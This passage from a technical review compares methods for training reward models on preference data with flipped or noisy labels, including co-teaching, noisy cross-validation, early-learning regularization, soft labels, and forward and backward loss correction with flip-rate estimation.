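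The improvement may also come simply from using two models instead of one, which needs checking. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on clothing photographs, fine-tuning two separately trained networks with co-teaching raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.9%. However, the 74.9% came from combining the two networks' predictions, so part of the gain may not come from the networks choosing each other's data.

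Zhang and colleagues included a control for this. They trained two reward models independently on HH-RLHF without added flips and combined them only when scoring responses. This ensemble scored 68.8 on RewardBench, compared with 76.4 and 77.6 for the two CRM models used separately. The differences were smaller on the other benchmarks. On the helpfulness part of RMB, for example, the ensemble scored 70.4 and the CRM models 71.3 and 70.3.

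They also paired a larger reward model with a smaller one, and both did better than with ordinary training. A weaker model can therefore still usefully choose data for a stronger one. Because the models differed in size, the experiment does not show how much it would help to pair equally strong models from separate pretraining runs.

The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' responses with reference responses. On prompts about helpfulness, the policy trained with CRM won 44% of comparisons and lost 14%, while the policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 32% and lost 25%. The policy trained with the rDPO reward model won 41% and lost 16%. On summaries, CRM's policy won 51% and the next best, trained with ROPO's loss, won 46%.

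### A small gap in detection

If CRM works by finding flipped labels, its models should detect them much better than an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues checked this on data with 40% of the labels flipped, looking at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under each finished model. Of these pairs, 83% had flipped labels for CRM and 78% for the ordinary model, compared with 40% for a random choice of pairs.

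Out of every 100 pairs, 40 have flipped labels. Dropping the 40 pairs with the highest loss under the CRM model would leave about 7 flipped labels among the remaining 60, or 11%. Ranking the pairs by the ordinary model's loss instead would leave about 9, or 15%, so the ordinary model would achieve nearly nine tenths of the CRM model's reduction in the error rate.

An alternative to CRM is therefore to train one ordinary reward model on all the data, drop the pairs with the highest loss and train a new model on the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison with this method. Their self-selection test is different because the model has to filter from early in training, when its losses are less reliable. The large gap on RewardBench is mostly between a model trained on filtered data and one trained on everything, so it is weak evidence on whether the filtering has to happen during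 training.

Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that co-teaching with BERT did not make wrong labels easier to identify by their loss. Zhang and colleagues tested detection only on randomly flipped labels, which are easier to find than errors that follow a pattern, so the 83% probably overstates how well CRM would find real annotation errors.

The 78% is also some evidence that the ordinary model had not fully memorized its training labels. If it had, a high loss would no longer have indicated a flipped label, and the share would have been close to 40%. Zhang and colleagues trained their HH-RLHF reward models for two epochs. If the model in this test had the same training, two epochs were not enough for it to memorize most of the flipped labels.

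### Cost and training in one pass

Two models need more memory and computation than one, so a fair comparison is with a single larger model. Zhang and colleagues made it with Qwen language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Costs are relative to ordinary training of the smaller model:

| Setup | RewardBench | Computation | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3B model | 69.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
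| One 7B model | 73.0 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| CRM with two 3B models | 77.2 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

CRM used about 12% more computation than the 7B model but less memory and time, and it scored 4.3 points higher. The developer can also discard one of the two models afterwards, so scoring responses takes no more resources than with any other 3B model.

CRM is harder to justify for a single epoch of training, because the exchange has less to correct. Its ordering of the data is also close to arbitrary in the first epoch, because the scoring layers still have random weights when the models sort the data. Zhang and colleagues trained for two epochs, and their results don't show how much of the gain appeared in the first.

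Noisy cross-validation suits one-pass training better, because each model judges only labels it did not train on. Hsu, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation*, applied it to 70,000 photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for signs of glaucoma. For a reward model, the procedure would be:

1. Split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping all comparisons for a prompt together.
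2. Train one reward model on each half for one epoch.
3. Have each model score the half it did not train on.
4. Drop or recheck the pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the scores.
5. Train a new reward model on the remaining pairs.

The two half-size runs together take as much compute as one ordinary run. Scoring takes about a third of a run, since it skips the more compute-intensive backward pass. Training the final model on 80% of the pairs brings the total to about 2.1 runs. That is similar to CRM, but the developer never has to hold two models in memory at once.

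Hsu and colleagues had a glaucoma specialist regrade 1,277 photographs with suspect labels, without seeing the original grades. The specialist agreed with the models rather than the original label more than 85% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for preference comparisons because more of them are near-ties. Two models trained on halves of one dataset can also still share a bias.

Hsu and colleagues' models were also much less reliable on the rarer class, correctly identifying fewer than half of the patients who needed a referral but about 90% of those who did not. Selecting across the whole dataset would have removed too many patients who needed a referral, so the researchers ranked each class separately and kept the original proportions. A developer could do the same with comparisons, ranking pairs whose preferred response is a refusal, or is the shorter one, separately from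 the rest. That might prevent the kind of safety loss seen with CRM.

### TREND: three models in a cycle

*TREND*, by Huang and colleagues, applies the exchange to simulated robot arms. It trains three small reward models that start with different weights and receive the comparisons in different orders. Model 1 selects pairs for model 2, model 2 for model 3, and model 3 for model 1, each choosing the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss.

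TREND also gives the robot one to three expert demonstrations, depending on the task. The robot imitates them before training starts and during reinforcement learning. The demonstrations help the robot directly and lead it to produce more informative clips for annotators to compare, but they don't affect how the reward models select labels.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped. TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts even at 40%, and it beat both PEBBLE and RIME when those methods had the same demonstrations. On the button-pressing task with 40% of the labels flipped, PEBBLE alone failed completely. Adding the exchange raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration as well raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the exchange prevented complete failure but did not give good results.

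More than half of the headline success rate on that task therefore depends on a demonstration. The 40% from the exchange alone includes the benefit that any filtering would bring. The exchange was compared with self-selection only on the hammer task, where the exchange did better.

When 40% of the labels were flipped, about 80% of the labels that TREND's models trained on were correct. So of every 100 pairs, the models kept about 48 correct labels and 12 flipped ones. Of the 40 labels they dropped, about 28 (70%) were flipped, compared with 83% for CRM's finished models.

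The researchers also replaced the simulated annotator with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which compared images of the robot. On the drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. The robot succeeded in about 20% of attempts with these labels alone, 40% with a demonstration and 90% with TREND. This result is useful evidence because the labeling errors were real and probably followed a pattern. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND struggled too.

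### Choosing the models and the settings

Two reward models are enough to start with. Huang and colleagues chose three partly because an odd number avoids ties, but ties cannot occur in their cycle because each model receives data from only one other. They did not compare three models with two, and adding a third increases the compute by half.

The best backbones are probably two models of similar quality from separate pretraining runs. They exchange only lists of pairs, so their tokenizers and score scales can differ. However, accuracy matters more than variety. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse, then checked samples of those decisions against human judgements. An older Llama-based reward model agreed with people on 69% of the kept pairs and 57% of the reversed ones. Combining it with an older Gemma-based model raised these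 figures only to 71% and 60%. The project's own two models reached 86% and 92%.

**Fraction to keep.** Experiments on digits and on comparisons support dropping different shares of the data. Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on MNIST with half the labels wrong. Accuracy was 91% when they dropped 50% of the examples, 99% when they dropped 62.5%, and 79% when they dropped 75%. Digits have few near-ties, and thousands of similar examples can replace a discarded one. With comparisons, Zhang and colleagues dropped 20% of the pairs when 20% had flipped labels, but only 30% when 40% did. Keeping between 70% and 90% gave competitive results. Keeping 80% is a reasonable default, and 70% is worth trying if the flip rate is clearly higher than 20%. To estimate that rate, Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data.

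**Which model to keep.** Zhang and colleagues tested both CRM models on held-out data and used the better one for reinforcement learning. The choice can depend on the test, since one of their models scored higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench and the other scored higher on both parts of RMB. The published CRM scores for unflipped HH-RLHF combine one model's RewardBench score with the other's scores on the remaining benchmarks, so a developer who keeps a single model should expect slightly lower scores. If the budget allows scoring every response twice, a developer could also test averaging the two models' scores, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were generally better than single reward models at guiding policies.

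## Adding early-learning regularization to the pairwise loss

Selecting pairs by their loss discards some correct labels along with the flipped ones. Early-learning regularization (ELR) keeps every pair and adds a loss term that penalizes departures from the model's earlier predictions. It worked well on photographs. On comparisons, it would probably make a reward model overconfident about near-ties, and training for a single epoch leaves almost no earlier predictions to use. Soft labels, which mix each label with a model's prediction, are a similar method with fewer drawbacks, and several groups have tried them on preference data.

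### The published method

Liu and colleagues add one term to the usual classification loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩).

Here p is the network's list of class probabilities for an example, and the target t is a running average of the network's predictions for that example. The inner product ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum, over all classes, of the two probabilities multiplied together. It equals the chance that two classes drawn independently, one from p and one from t, are the same. The logarithm falls without limit as that chance approaches 1, so the term rewards confident agreement with the target. The constant λ sets the strength of the term.

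At each visit to an example, the new target is m times the old target plus (1 − m) times the current prediction. Liu and colleagues set the momentum m to 0.7 or 0.9.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, ELR raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. When the errors depended on the true class, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.1%. On a million clothing photographs with real label errors, it raised a pretrained network's accuracy by less, from 69.1% to 72.9%.

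The best λ on CIFAR-10 was 3 for random errors and 1 for class-dependent errors. It was 7 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Performance changed little with λ but depended heavily on the averaging. With 60% random errors, ELR reached 86% accuracy with averaging, but only 38% when the target was the current prediction.

### The same loss for a pair

Liu and colleagues did not apply ELR to comparisons, but their loss can be adapted by substitution. The algebra below is not in their paper, and no one has tested it experimentally.

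Let A be the response that most careful annotators prefer and B the other one. Let p be the model's probability that A is better, σ(score of A − score of B), and let t be the target for the same event. The label y is 1 if it names A and 0 if it names B. Then

s = pt + (1 − p)(1 − t)

takes the place of ⟨p, t⟩, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is

slope = (p − y) − λ(2t − 1) p(1 − p)/(1 − s).

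A positive slope means that training lowers A's score relative to B's.

For a flipped pair with y = 0 and p = t = 0.8, s is 0.68, the label contributes 0.8 to the slope, and the regularizer contributes −0.3λ. With λ = 1, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the model still learns the wrong label, but more slowly. With λ = 3, the slope is −0.1, so training raises A's score despite the label. The two contributions cancel when λ is about 2.7.

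A target that lags behind the prediction protects better against flipped labels. If p has dropped to 0.5 while t is still 0.8, the label contributes 0.5 to the gradient and the regularizer contributes −0.3λ, so a λ of 1.7 is enough to stop p from falling further. If the target keeps pace with the prediction, no λ of 2 or less can stop the model from eventually memorizing the flipped label.

The term also strengthens the gradient from correctly labelled pairs. On such a pair with p = t = 0.9, the label contributes −0.1 and the regularizer −0.4λ, so λ = 1 makes the gradient five times as large. Liu and colleagues wanted this effect because it stops wrongly labelled photographs from dominating late in training. It looks less useful for reward models, which already tend to memorize clear preferences by widening their margins. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest designing losses that encourage memorization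 of low-margin pairs, whereas ELR would favour high-margin ones.

The margin keeps growing for as long as training continues, because the regularizer's contribution to the gradient approaches −λ/2 as p and t approach 1 together. A developer could cap the probability used in the added term. With a cap at 99%, the term would stop increasing the margin once it reached 4.6.

### What happens to near-ties

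When the target has caught up with the prediction, so that t = p, the regularizer's contribution simplifies to −λ(p − ½). This pushes every pair away from an even split. Suppose the model gives many similar pairs the same probability p, and a share q of their labels name A. The average slope is zero when p − q = λ(p − ½), which rearranges to

p − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − λ), for λ < 1.

The table shows where the model's probability comes to rest:

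| Share of labels for A | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 60% | certainty |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 70% | certainty |
| 70% | 70% | 79% | 90% | certainty |

Some sharpening is useful if labels have been flipped. Uniform flips at a rate ε shrink each preference's distance from ½ by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so setting λ = 2ε restores the original distance exactly. For a flip rate of 15%, λ would be 0.3. But if no labels were flipped, the same setting turns a 60–40 preference into 64–36. The developer therefore needs an estimate of the flip rate to choose λ, and loss correction can use that estimate without a target.

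Liu and colleagues chose only λ values of 1 or higher, which drive the model to certainty. Above 1, the early prediction can outweigh the labels. With λ = 3 and 60% of the labels for A, a model that initially gives A a probability above 45% becomes certain of A, and one that starts below 45% becomes certain of B. Such certainty does little harm with photographs, where near-certainty is usually justified. A reward model trained this way would give near-ties margins as large as those of clear preferences, and reinforcement learning would then optimize strongly for differences that people barely care about.

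These results depend on three assumptions:

- The target has caught up with the prediction.
- The model treats similar pairs alike and has not memorized them one by one.
- The formula gives a probability between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, this requires q to be between 25% and 75%. Outside that range the model heads for certainty.

A short training run may also end well before the model converges, so the distortion in practice could be smaller than in the table.

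### Finding a target in a single epoch

ELR would do almost nothing if copied unchanged into a one-epoch run, because it sets every entry of the target to zero at the start and fills it in gradually. Liu and colleagues trained for 120 to 150 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and for 10 on the clothing photographs. With m = 0.7 and a steady prediction of p = 0.8, the regularizer contributes −0.04λ on the first visit to a pair and −0.11λ on the third, compared with −0.3λ once the target is full.

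The pairwise version is also easy to initialize incorrectly. The published target has a separate entry for each class, so zeros mean "no information yet". If the code stores a single number t instead, starting it at zero means that B is certainly better.

Using the current prediction as a full-strength target would avoid the slow start, but that setting dropped to 38% on CIFAR-10. Better targets could come from three sources.

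The developer can compute the targets from a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the training model's weights. In one set of Liu and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy from 90.8% to 92.1% with 40% random errors, and from 72.5% to 76.5% with 80% random errors. Their averaging constant of 0.997 covers roughly the last 330 updates, or about 43,000 pairs in batches of 128. In a one-epoch run, the copy would not yet have trained on the current pair, so that pair's label could not have influenced its prediction. However, the copy would be so similar to the current model that t would be close to p, and the near-tie algebra would apply almost exactly.

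A checkpoint saved after a previous run can score every pair before a new run starts. If it trained on the same pairs, it may have memorized some of the flipped labels. Scoring the pairs by noisy cross-validation avoids this.

**Other reward models.** An ensemble or an existing open model could supply the targets, though it may share the new model's biases.

Another problem is that the ELR term pulls the model's probability towards whichever response the target favours, not towards the target's value. Suppose the target is fixed at 80% for A, and 60% of the labels on similar pairs name A. With λ = 3, the model's probability for A settles at about 95%, higher than both the target and the share of labels naming A.

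Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty that pulls the network's predictions towards the target's value. It was based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. With a small λ, the image network still memorized wrong labels. A larger λ delayed memorization, but the network also overfitted its own early predictions. One reason is that a running average lags behind a rising probability, so the penalty limits the network's confidence even where high confidence is justified, as it is for photographs.

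That restraint may be an advantage for comparisons. The Kullback–Leibler penalty amounts to training on a soft label, a weighted average of the original label and the target. In the example above, λ = 3 gives 75%, which lies between the labels and the target. Delaying memorization may also be enough when training lasts only one or two epochs.

### Tests on preference data

No published work appears to test ELR on a reward model. Pan and colleagues benchmarked 15 established noisy-label methods, but not ELR. The closest method they tested is CDR, which also tries to preserve early learning, but in a different way. CDR reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.080 on HelpSteer and from 0.089 to 0.079 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues' own method reduced it to 0.063 and 0.057, respectively.

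Their setup would suit a first test of ELR. They trained small three-layer networks on frozen features from an existing reward model, for up to 600 epochs with early stopping. Training such small networks for many epochs takes little compute, and the repeated passes build up a history of predictions for every example. The benchmark labels single responses as good or bad, so a test of the pairwise loss would need comparisons. The setup also wouldn't show what happens when the whole language model is trainable.

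### Iterative data smoothing

The most direct test of soft labels from a reward model's own predictions comes from Zhu and colleagues, who gave the theorem about one gradient step. Their method, iterative data smoothing, trains the model for an epoch and then updates every label:

new label = (1 − w) × old label + w × the model's current probability.

They set w to 0.7. Suppose a flipped label marks B as the better response, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.2. The label starts at 1 and falls to 0.44 after one epoch, so it slightly favours A. If the model's prediction stays the same, the label falls to 0.27 after the second epoch. For a near-tie where the model gives the label a probability of 0.55, the label falls from 1 to 0.69 and then to 0.59. A correct label that the model wrongly gives a probability of 0.2 also falls to 0.44, so the method relies heavily on what the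 model learned in the first epoch.

On the relabelled HH-RLHF data, ordinary training overfitted after one or two epochs, while the test loss with iterative data smoothing fell until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues then took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method and used it as the reward model for reinforcement learning. They measured the true reward with the larger model that had supplied the labels. It began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the one trained by iterative data smoothing.

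On a dataset of summaries, accuracy fell little in the later epochs of ordinary training, yet the policies still differed clearly in true reward. Neither dataset contained flipped labels. The results show that soft labels help with random disagreement on close pairs, but provide little evidence about how well they handle consistently wrong labels.

Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because one bad round of labels can harm the model. This requires a large validation set, and if flips are the main concern, its labels need to be better than the training labels.

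The paper's theory seems too pessimistic. One theorem states that the only stable end point is a probability of 50% for every pair, which would mean the method works only if training stops in time. But the theorem's equations do not match the published update rule. Suppose a pair has ten labels, eight for A and two for B, and the model gives A a probability of 80%. Under the published rule with w = 0.7, the eight labels for A move from 1 to 0.86 and the two for B move from 0 to 0.56. Their average is still 0.80, so nothing pushes the model towards 50%. The theorem's equations instead give the two labels for B a value of 0.14, as if the model were as confident in them as in the other eight, and the average drops to 0.72.

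The paper's main intuition still holds after this correction. Scores start out equal and move faster for pairs with many comparisons. The predictions for those pairs end up near the share of votes each response received, while labels on rarely compared pairs soften before the scores have moved far. Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant that reduces the weight of uncertain pairs instead of changing their labels. It has a better end point in theory, but it overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments.

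### A later version for preference optimization

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) adapts the idea to DPO and similar methods. Its soft labels, called dynamic labels, move towards the value at which they would stop changing the model. For a pair with only one comparison, that value is the model's current probability, so the update has the same form as iterative data smoothing. The aim differs slightly because scores in Zhu and colleagues' theory start out equal, whereas a language model that is already good has preferences worth keeping. The method in *Sail into the Headwind* is therefore meant to keep the model near its starting point on rarely compared pairs.

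The paper compares its full method with a version that lacks dynamic labels. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length:

| Starting model and data | Without dynamic labels | With dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base, HelpSteer2 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B base, UltraFeedback | 23.7 | 27.0 |
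| Llama-3-8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 46.9 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels helped in all four settings, both on this benchmark and on a second one, Arena-Hard. Constant label smoothing was less reliable. It beat ordinary DPO by 0.5 to 1.4 points in three settings but did 1.5 points worse in the fourth. The researchers did not flip any labels, so these gains may come from better handling of rare comparisons and near-ties.

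### Soft labels from an ensemble

Besides reversing suspect labels, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* tested softening them. One of the paper's methods trained a new reward model with softened labels on every pair to which the ten-model ensemble gave a negative average margin. The ensemble only decided which labels to soften. The amount was a constant α, so the loss became

(1 − α) × loss for the original label + α × loss for the opposite label.

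For the 10% of pairs with the lowest average margins, softening the labels reduced the harm, as did reversing them. For pairs near the middle, where the responses were hard to tell apart, soft labels had almost no effect on validation performance. If performance means accuracy, this is unsurprising, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and a soft label on a near-tie mainly limits the margin.

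The method also added an adaptive margin, which pushes the model toward a larger score difference on pairs that the ensemble ranked confidently. The printed formula subtracts the ensemble's margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so it presumably belongs inside the logistic function. There, its effect would be similar to ELR's. If the ensemble and the labels both gave a 60–40 preference for a pair, the new model would learn about 69–31, because its margin would be the sum of theirs. A developer who wants calibrated scores should therefore test soft labels without the adaptive margin.

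The new reward models made reinforcement learning more stable. Without a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model drifted rapidly and erratically late in training, while policies trained with reward models that used reversed or softened labels drifted steadily. In GPT-4 evaluations, the paper's methods clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

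The researchers also tried traditional noisy-label methods, which they don't name, and found them poorly suited to preferences because most ignore differences between individual examples. ELR doesn't have this problem because its target is specific to each example.

Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, takes much less compute than training ten models, but results have been mixed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training simulated robots from comparisons, replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 and found only marginal gains. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a language model to name the better response, calls label smoothing critical to its results. Label smoothing treats flipped and correct labels alike, so any benefit comes from limiting the model's confidence in general.

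### Keeping a model from repeating itself

Soft labels made from a model's own predictions add less information than they appear to. If every soft label equalled the current prediction, the slope of the loss would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Using an equal mix of the prediction and the original label halves each update, but the model still settles at the average label. A 60–40 preference therefore stays at 60–40. This is better than ELR for near-ties, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. Mixed labels help by making the model less likely to memorize individual labels.

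Work on self-training, in which a reward model labels new comparisons to train on, has found the same limit. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) keeps only the labels the model assigns confidently, because training on all of them would reproduce the original model's performance. Keeping only confident labels also removes the near-ties. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), a reward model improved by training on its own noisy labels, but after several rounds similar data helped little and could even do harm.

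*PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, takes two precautions that would also suit soft labels. It holds the model's labels fixed during each round of training, and it reinitializes the reward model before the next round. Reinitializing prevents errors stored in the weights from carrying over directly, though errors in the labels still can.

For a reward model trained for one epoch, the most promising approach is to score every pair by noisy cross-validation, mix the resulting probabilities with the original labels, and train a new model from the pretrained weights on these fixed soft labels for one epoch. A weight of 0.5 on the predictions is a cautious starting point. If the held-out model gives a flipped label a probability of 0.2, the mixed label is 0.6, and the loss is lowest at a margin of only 0.4 in the wrong direction. A correct label with a predicted probability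 of 0.8 becomes 0.9. The higher weight of 0.7 that Zhu and colleagues used would reverse the flipped label, but it would also reverse any correct label to which the held-out model gave a probability that low.

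## Estimating the flip rate and correcting for it

Flipped labels pull every preference towards an even split. Loss correction can undo this, even in a single epoch, if the developer knows the flip rate ε, but mixing labels with a model's own predictions does not. The flip rate is hard to estimate because a flip and an honest minority vote look the same in the data.

### Anchor points

In classification, the usual way to estimate the noise-transition matrix starts from anchor points, which are examples whose true class is certain. Suppose a photograph certainly shows a cat, and a network trained on noisy labels predicts an 80% chance that its label is "cat" and a 15% chance that it is "dog". Those probabilities belong in the "cat" row of the matrix. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data*, follow these steps for pairs of photographs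 labelled only as "same class" or "different class":

1. Train a network on the noisy labels without any correction.
2. For each class, treat the photographs that the network assigns to it most confidently as anchor points.
3. Read the matrix off the network's predictions for those photographs.
4. Train again with the matrix as a fixed final layer.

The last step is forward correction. The network predicts the true class, the extra layer turns this into a prediction of the recorded label, and the loss compares that prediction with the label in the data. Backward correction leaves the predictions unchanged and instead combines the losses for all possible labels so that the effect of the errors cancels out on average.

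### Forward and backward correction for a pair

For a comparison with margin Δ, each correction fits on one line:

forward loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]

backward loss = −log σ(Δ) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]Δ

Forward correction of reward models goes back at least to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents in simulated robotics and Atari games from human comparisons. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which is forward correction with ε = 5%.

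*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduces the backward form under the name robust DPO and extends it to reward models. The paper defines it as a weighted difference between the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite label, which simplifies to the line above. For the beach pair, with a margin of 0.8, the ordinary loss on the right label is 0.37. With ε = 20%, the backward loss is 0.10 if the label is right and 1.44 if it has flipped. Since 80% of such labels are right, the average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.37, the same as without flips.

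The two corrections treat a suspect label in opposite ways. The table shows how strongly one label pushes its margin up when ε is 20%, depending on the probability that the model gives to that label:

| Loss | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Backward | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Forward | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

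Backward correction produces the largest gradients for the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that each flipped label then does more harm, but correct labels also produce larger gradients and there are more of them. However large the margin is, the size of the gradient with respect to it never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is a third here. If a pair has only one label and the network can memorize it, the margin therefore keeps growing at a steady rate.

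Forward correction gives almost no weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts, so it works like a gradual version of small-loss selection. It also has the same weakness. If a model has learned only to favour length, forward correction will give almost no weight to the labels that could correct the model.

With enough labels on similar pairs, both corrections bring the model's probability for response A to (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the share of labels that favour A. For q = 77% and ε = 20%, that is 95%. Label smoothing with the same ε moves the probability in the opposite direction, from 77% to 66%.

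Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the backward loss on film reviews written by GPT-2 Large, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After reinforcement learning, the average true reward was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction, compared with 0.99 when no labels were flipped. These conditions were close to ideal for the method, because the flips were uniform and the pairs with the closest scores had been removed.

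Correction cannot restore the information that flips destroy. According to bounds that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derived for a simplified policy, robust DPO at a flip rate of ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Why anchors are hard to find

A developer looking for anchor points among comparisons would pick the pairs with the clearest winner and count how often their labels agree with it. Suppose the labels agree 90% of the time. If careful annotators would be unanimous on these pairs, the flip rate is 10%. If only 95% of them would choose the winner, some of the disagreement is honest, and solving 0.90 = 0.95(1 − ε) + 0.05ε gives a flip rate of 5.6%. The estimate is very sensitive to this assumption:

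| Careful annotators who prefer the winner | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% |
| 98% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 5.6% |
| 92% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0% |

The label on a photograph of a cat is close enough to certain that this doesn't matter much, but annotators comparing two responses to an open-ended question may agree less than 95% of the time.

Estimating ε directly from a reward model's predicted probabilities, as in the third step above, adds another problem, because those probabilities depend on how the model was trained. A model that has trained briefly at a low learning rate may never give any pair a probability above 80%, which would suggest a flip rate of 20% even if no labels had flipped. A model that has memorized its labels gives probabilities near 100%, which would suggest no flips. It is better to count how often the labels disagree with the model on pairs it has not trained on,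 and to choose those pairs by the size of the score difference, without looking at the label. Choosing the pairs where the labeled winner outscores the loser by the most would select labels that agree with the model and make the flip rate look too low.

### Relabelling, cross-validation and automatic flagging

**Relabelling a sample.** If an expert disagrees with 32% of the original labels, the flip rate is probably well below 32%, since experts also disagree with one another. A second expert who independently labels the same pairs makes it possible to subtract that disagreement. Let d be the rate at which an expert disagrees with the original label, and h the rate at which two experts disagree. If flips are equally likely on all pairs, then

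ε = (d − h)/(1 − 2h).

With d = 32% and h = 20%, the flip rate is 0.12/0.60 = 20%. A sample of 500 pairs gives a standard error of about three percentage points. If the flip rate varies across pairs, the formula gives an average that weights clear pairs more heavily, which is useful because flips do the most harm there. The estimate still misses any bias that the experts share with the original annotators.

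The developer can also choose ε by cross-validation, training with several values and testing each model on held-out comparisons. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest this when the flip rate is unknown. Accuracy is a poor guide because it depends only on the sign of the margins, and correction mainly changes their size. The forward loss on held-out labels is better, and it can work even if those labels contain flips, because the Bradley–Terry model links different pairs.

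Suppose the true margin is 2 between a good and a fair response and 2 between a fair and a poor one, so it is 4 between good and poor. At a flip rate of ε = 10%, the better response receives 80.5% of the labels in each of the first two comparisons and 88.6% in the third. A model that assumes no flips would infer smaller margins from the first two comparisons and predict 94.4% for the third. A model with ε = 10% fits all three figures. However, if real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same gap between 94.4% and 88.6% can appear without any flips.

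The backward loss can't be used this way, because a larger ε subtracts a larger multiple of the margin and so lowers the loss of any model whose average margin is positive.

**Automatic flagging.** Cleanlab, the tool that Pan and colleagues ran on five datasets, looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. The results range from 1.4% to 47.8%:

| Dataset | Labels checked | Flagged |
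|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Annotators were probably not thirty times more careless in one dataset than in another. Near-ties alone can produce high estimates of the flip rate. If annotators would split 95 to 5 on half the pairs in a dataset and 55 to 45 on the other half, a perfect model contradicts 25% of the labels even when none have flipped.

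The kind of label probably affects the figures too. The three datasets with low figures contain ratings of individual responses, which Pan and colleagues converted into two classes. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. The 321,600 labels checked in HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that every chosen response was labelled good and every rejected one bad. If so, a good answer that lost to a slightly better one would look mislabelled, even though the comparison was right.

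Using these figures as flip rates would seriously harm training. With ε = 39%, both corrections push a pair's margin towards infinity once more than 61% of the labels on similar pairs favour one response. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* provides a second, much lower automatic estimate for HH-RLHF, based on a ten-model ensemble that contradicted about a quarter of the labels. Near-ties inflate that estimate too.

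### FA-DPO: a separate flip rate for each pair

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses the forward loss but gives each pair its own flip probability. A logistic regression predicts that probability from three kinds of feature:

- *Length:* the average length of the two responses and the difference between them.
- *Perplexity:* how predictable the language model finds the two responses, again as an average and a difference.
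- *Reward:* the average of DPO's implicit scores and the size of the difference between them.

Longer or less predictable responses may be harder to judge, and pairs with a small score difference may be easy to confuse. All the differences are absolute values, so swapping the two responses doesn't change the predicted flip probability.

If annotators favour long answers, a label for the longer response is wrong more often than a label for the shorter one. FA-DPO cannot capture this important kind of error because it has to give both labels the same flip probability. It can learn that labels are less reliable when the responses differ greatly in length, but not which of the two labels is more likely to be wrong.

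First, a warm-up trains the flip model using what the language model has learned early on. Training then alternates between the two models, for example with 50 batches for the language model followed by 20 for the flip model. The warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99% on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with much larger quality differences, when 20% of the labels were flipped.

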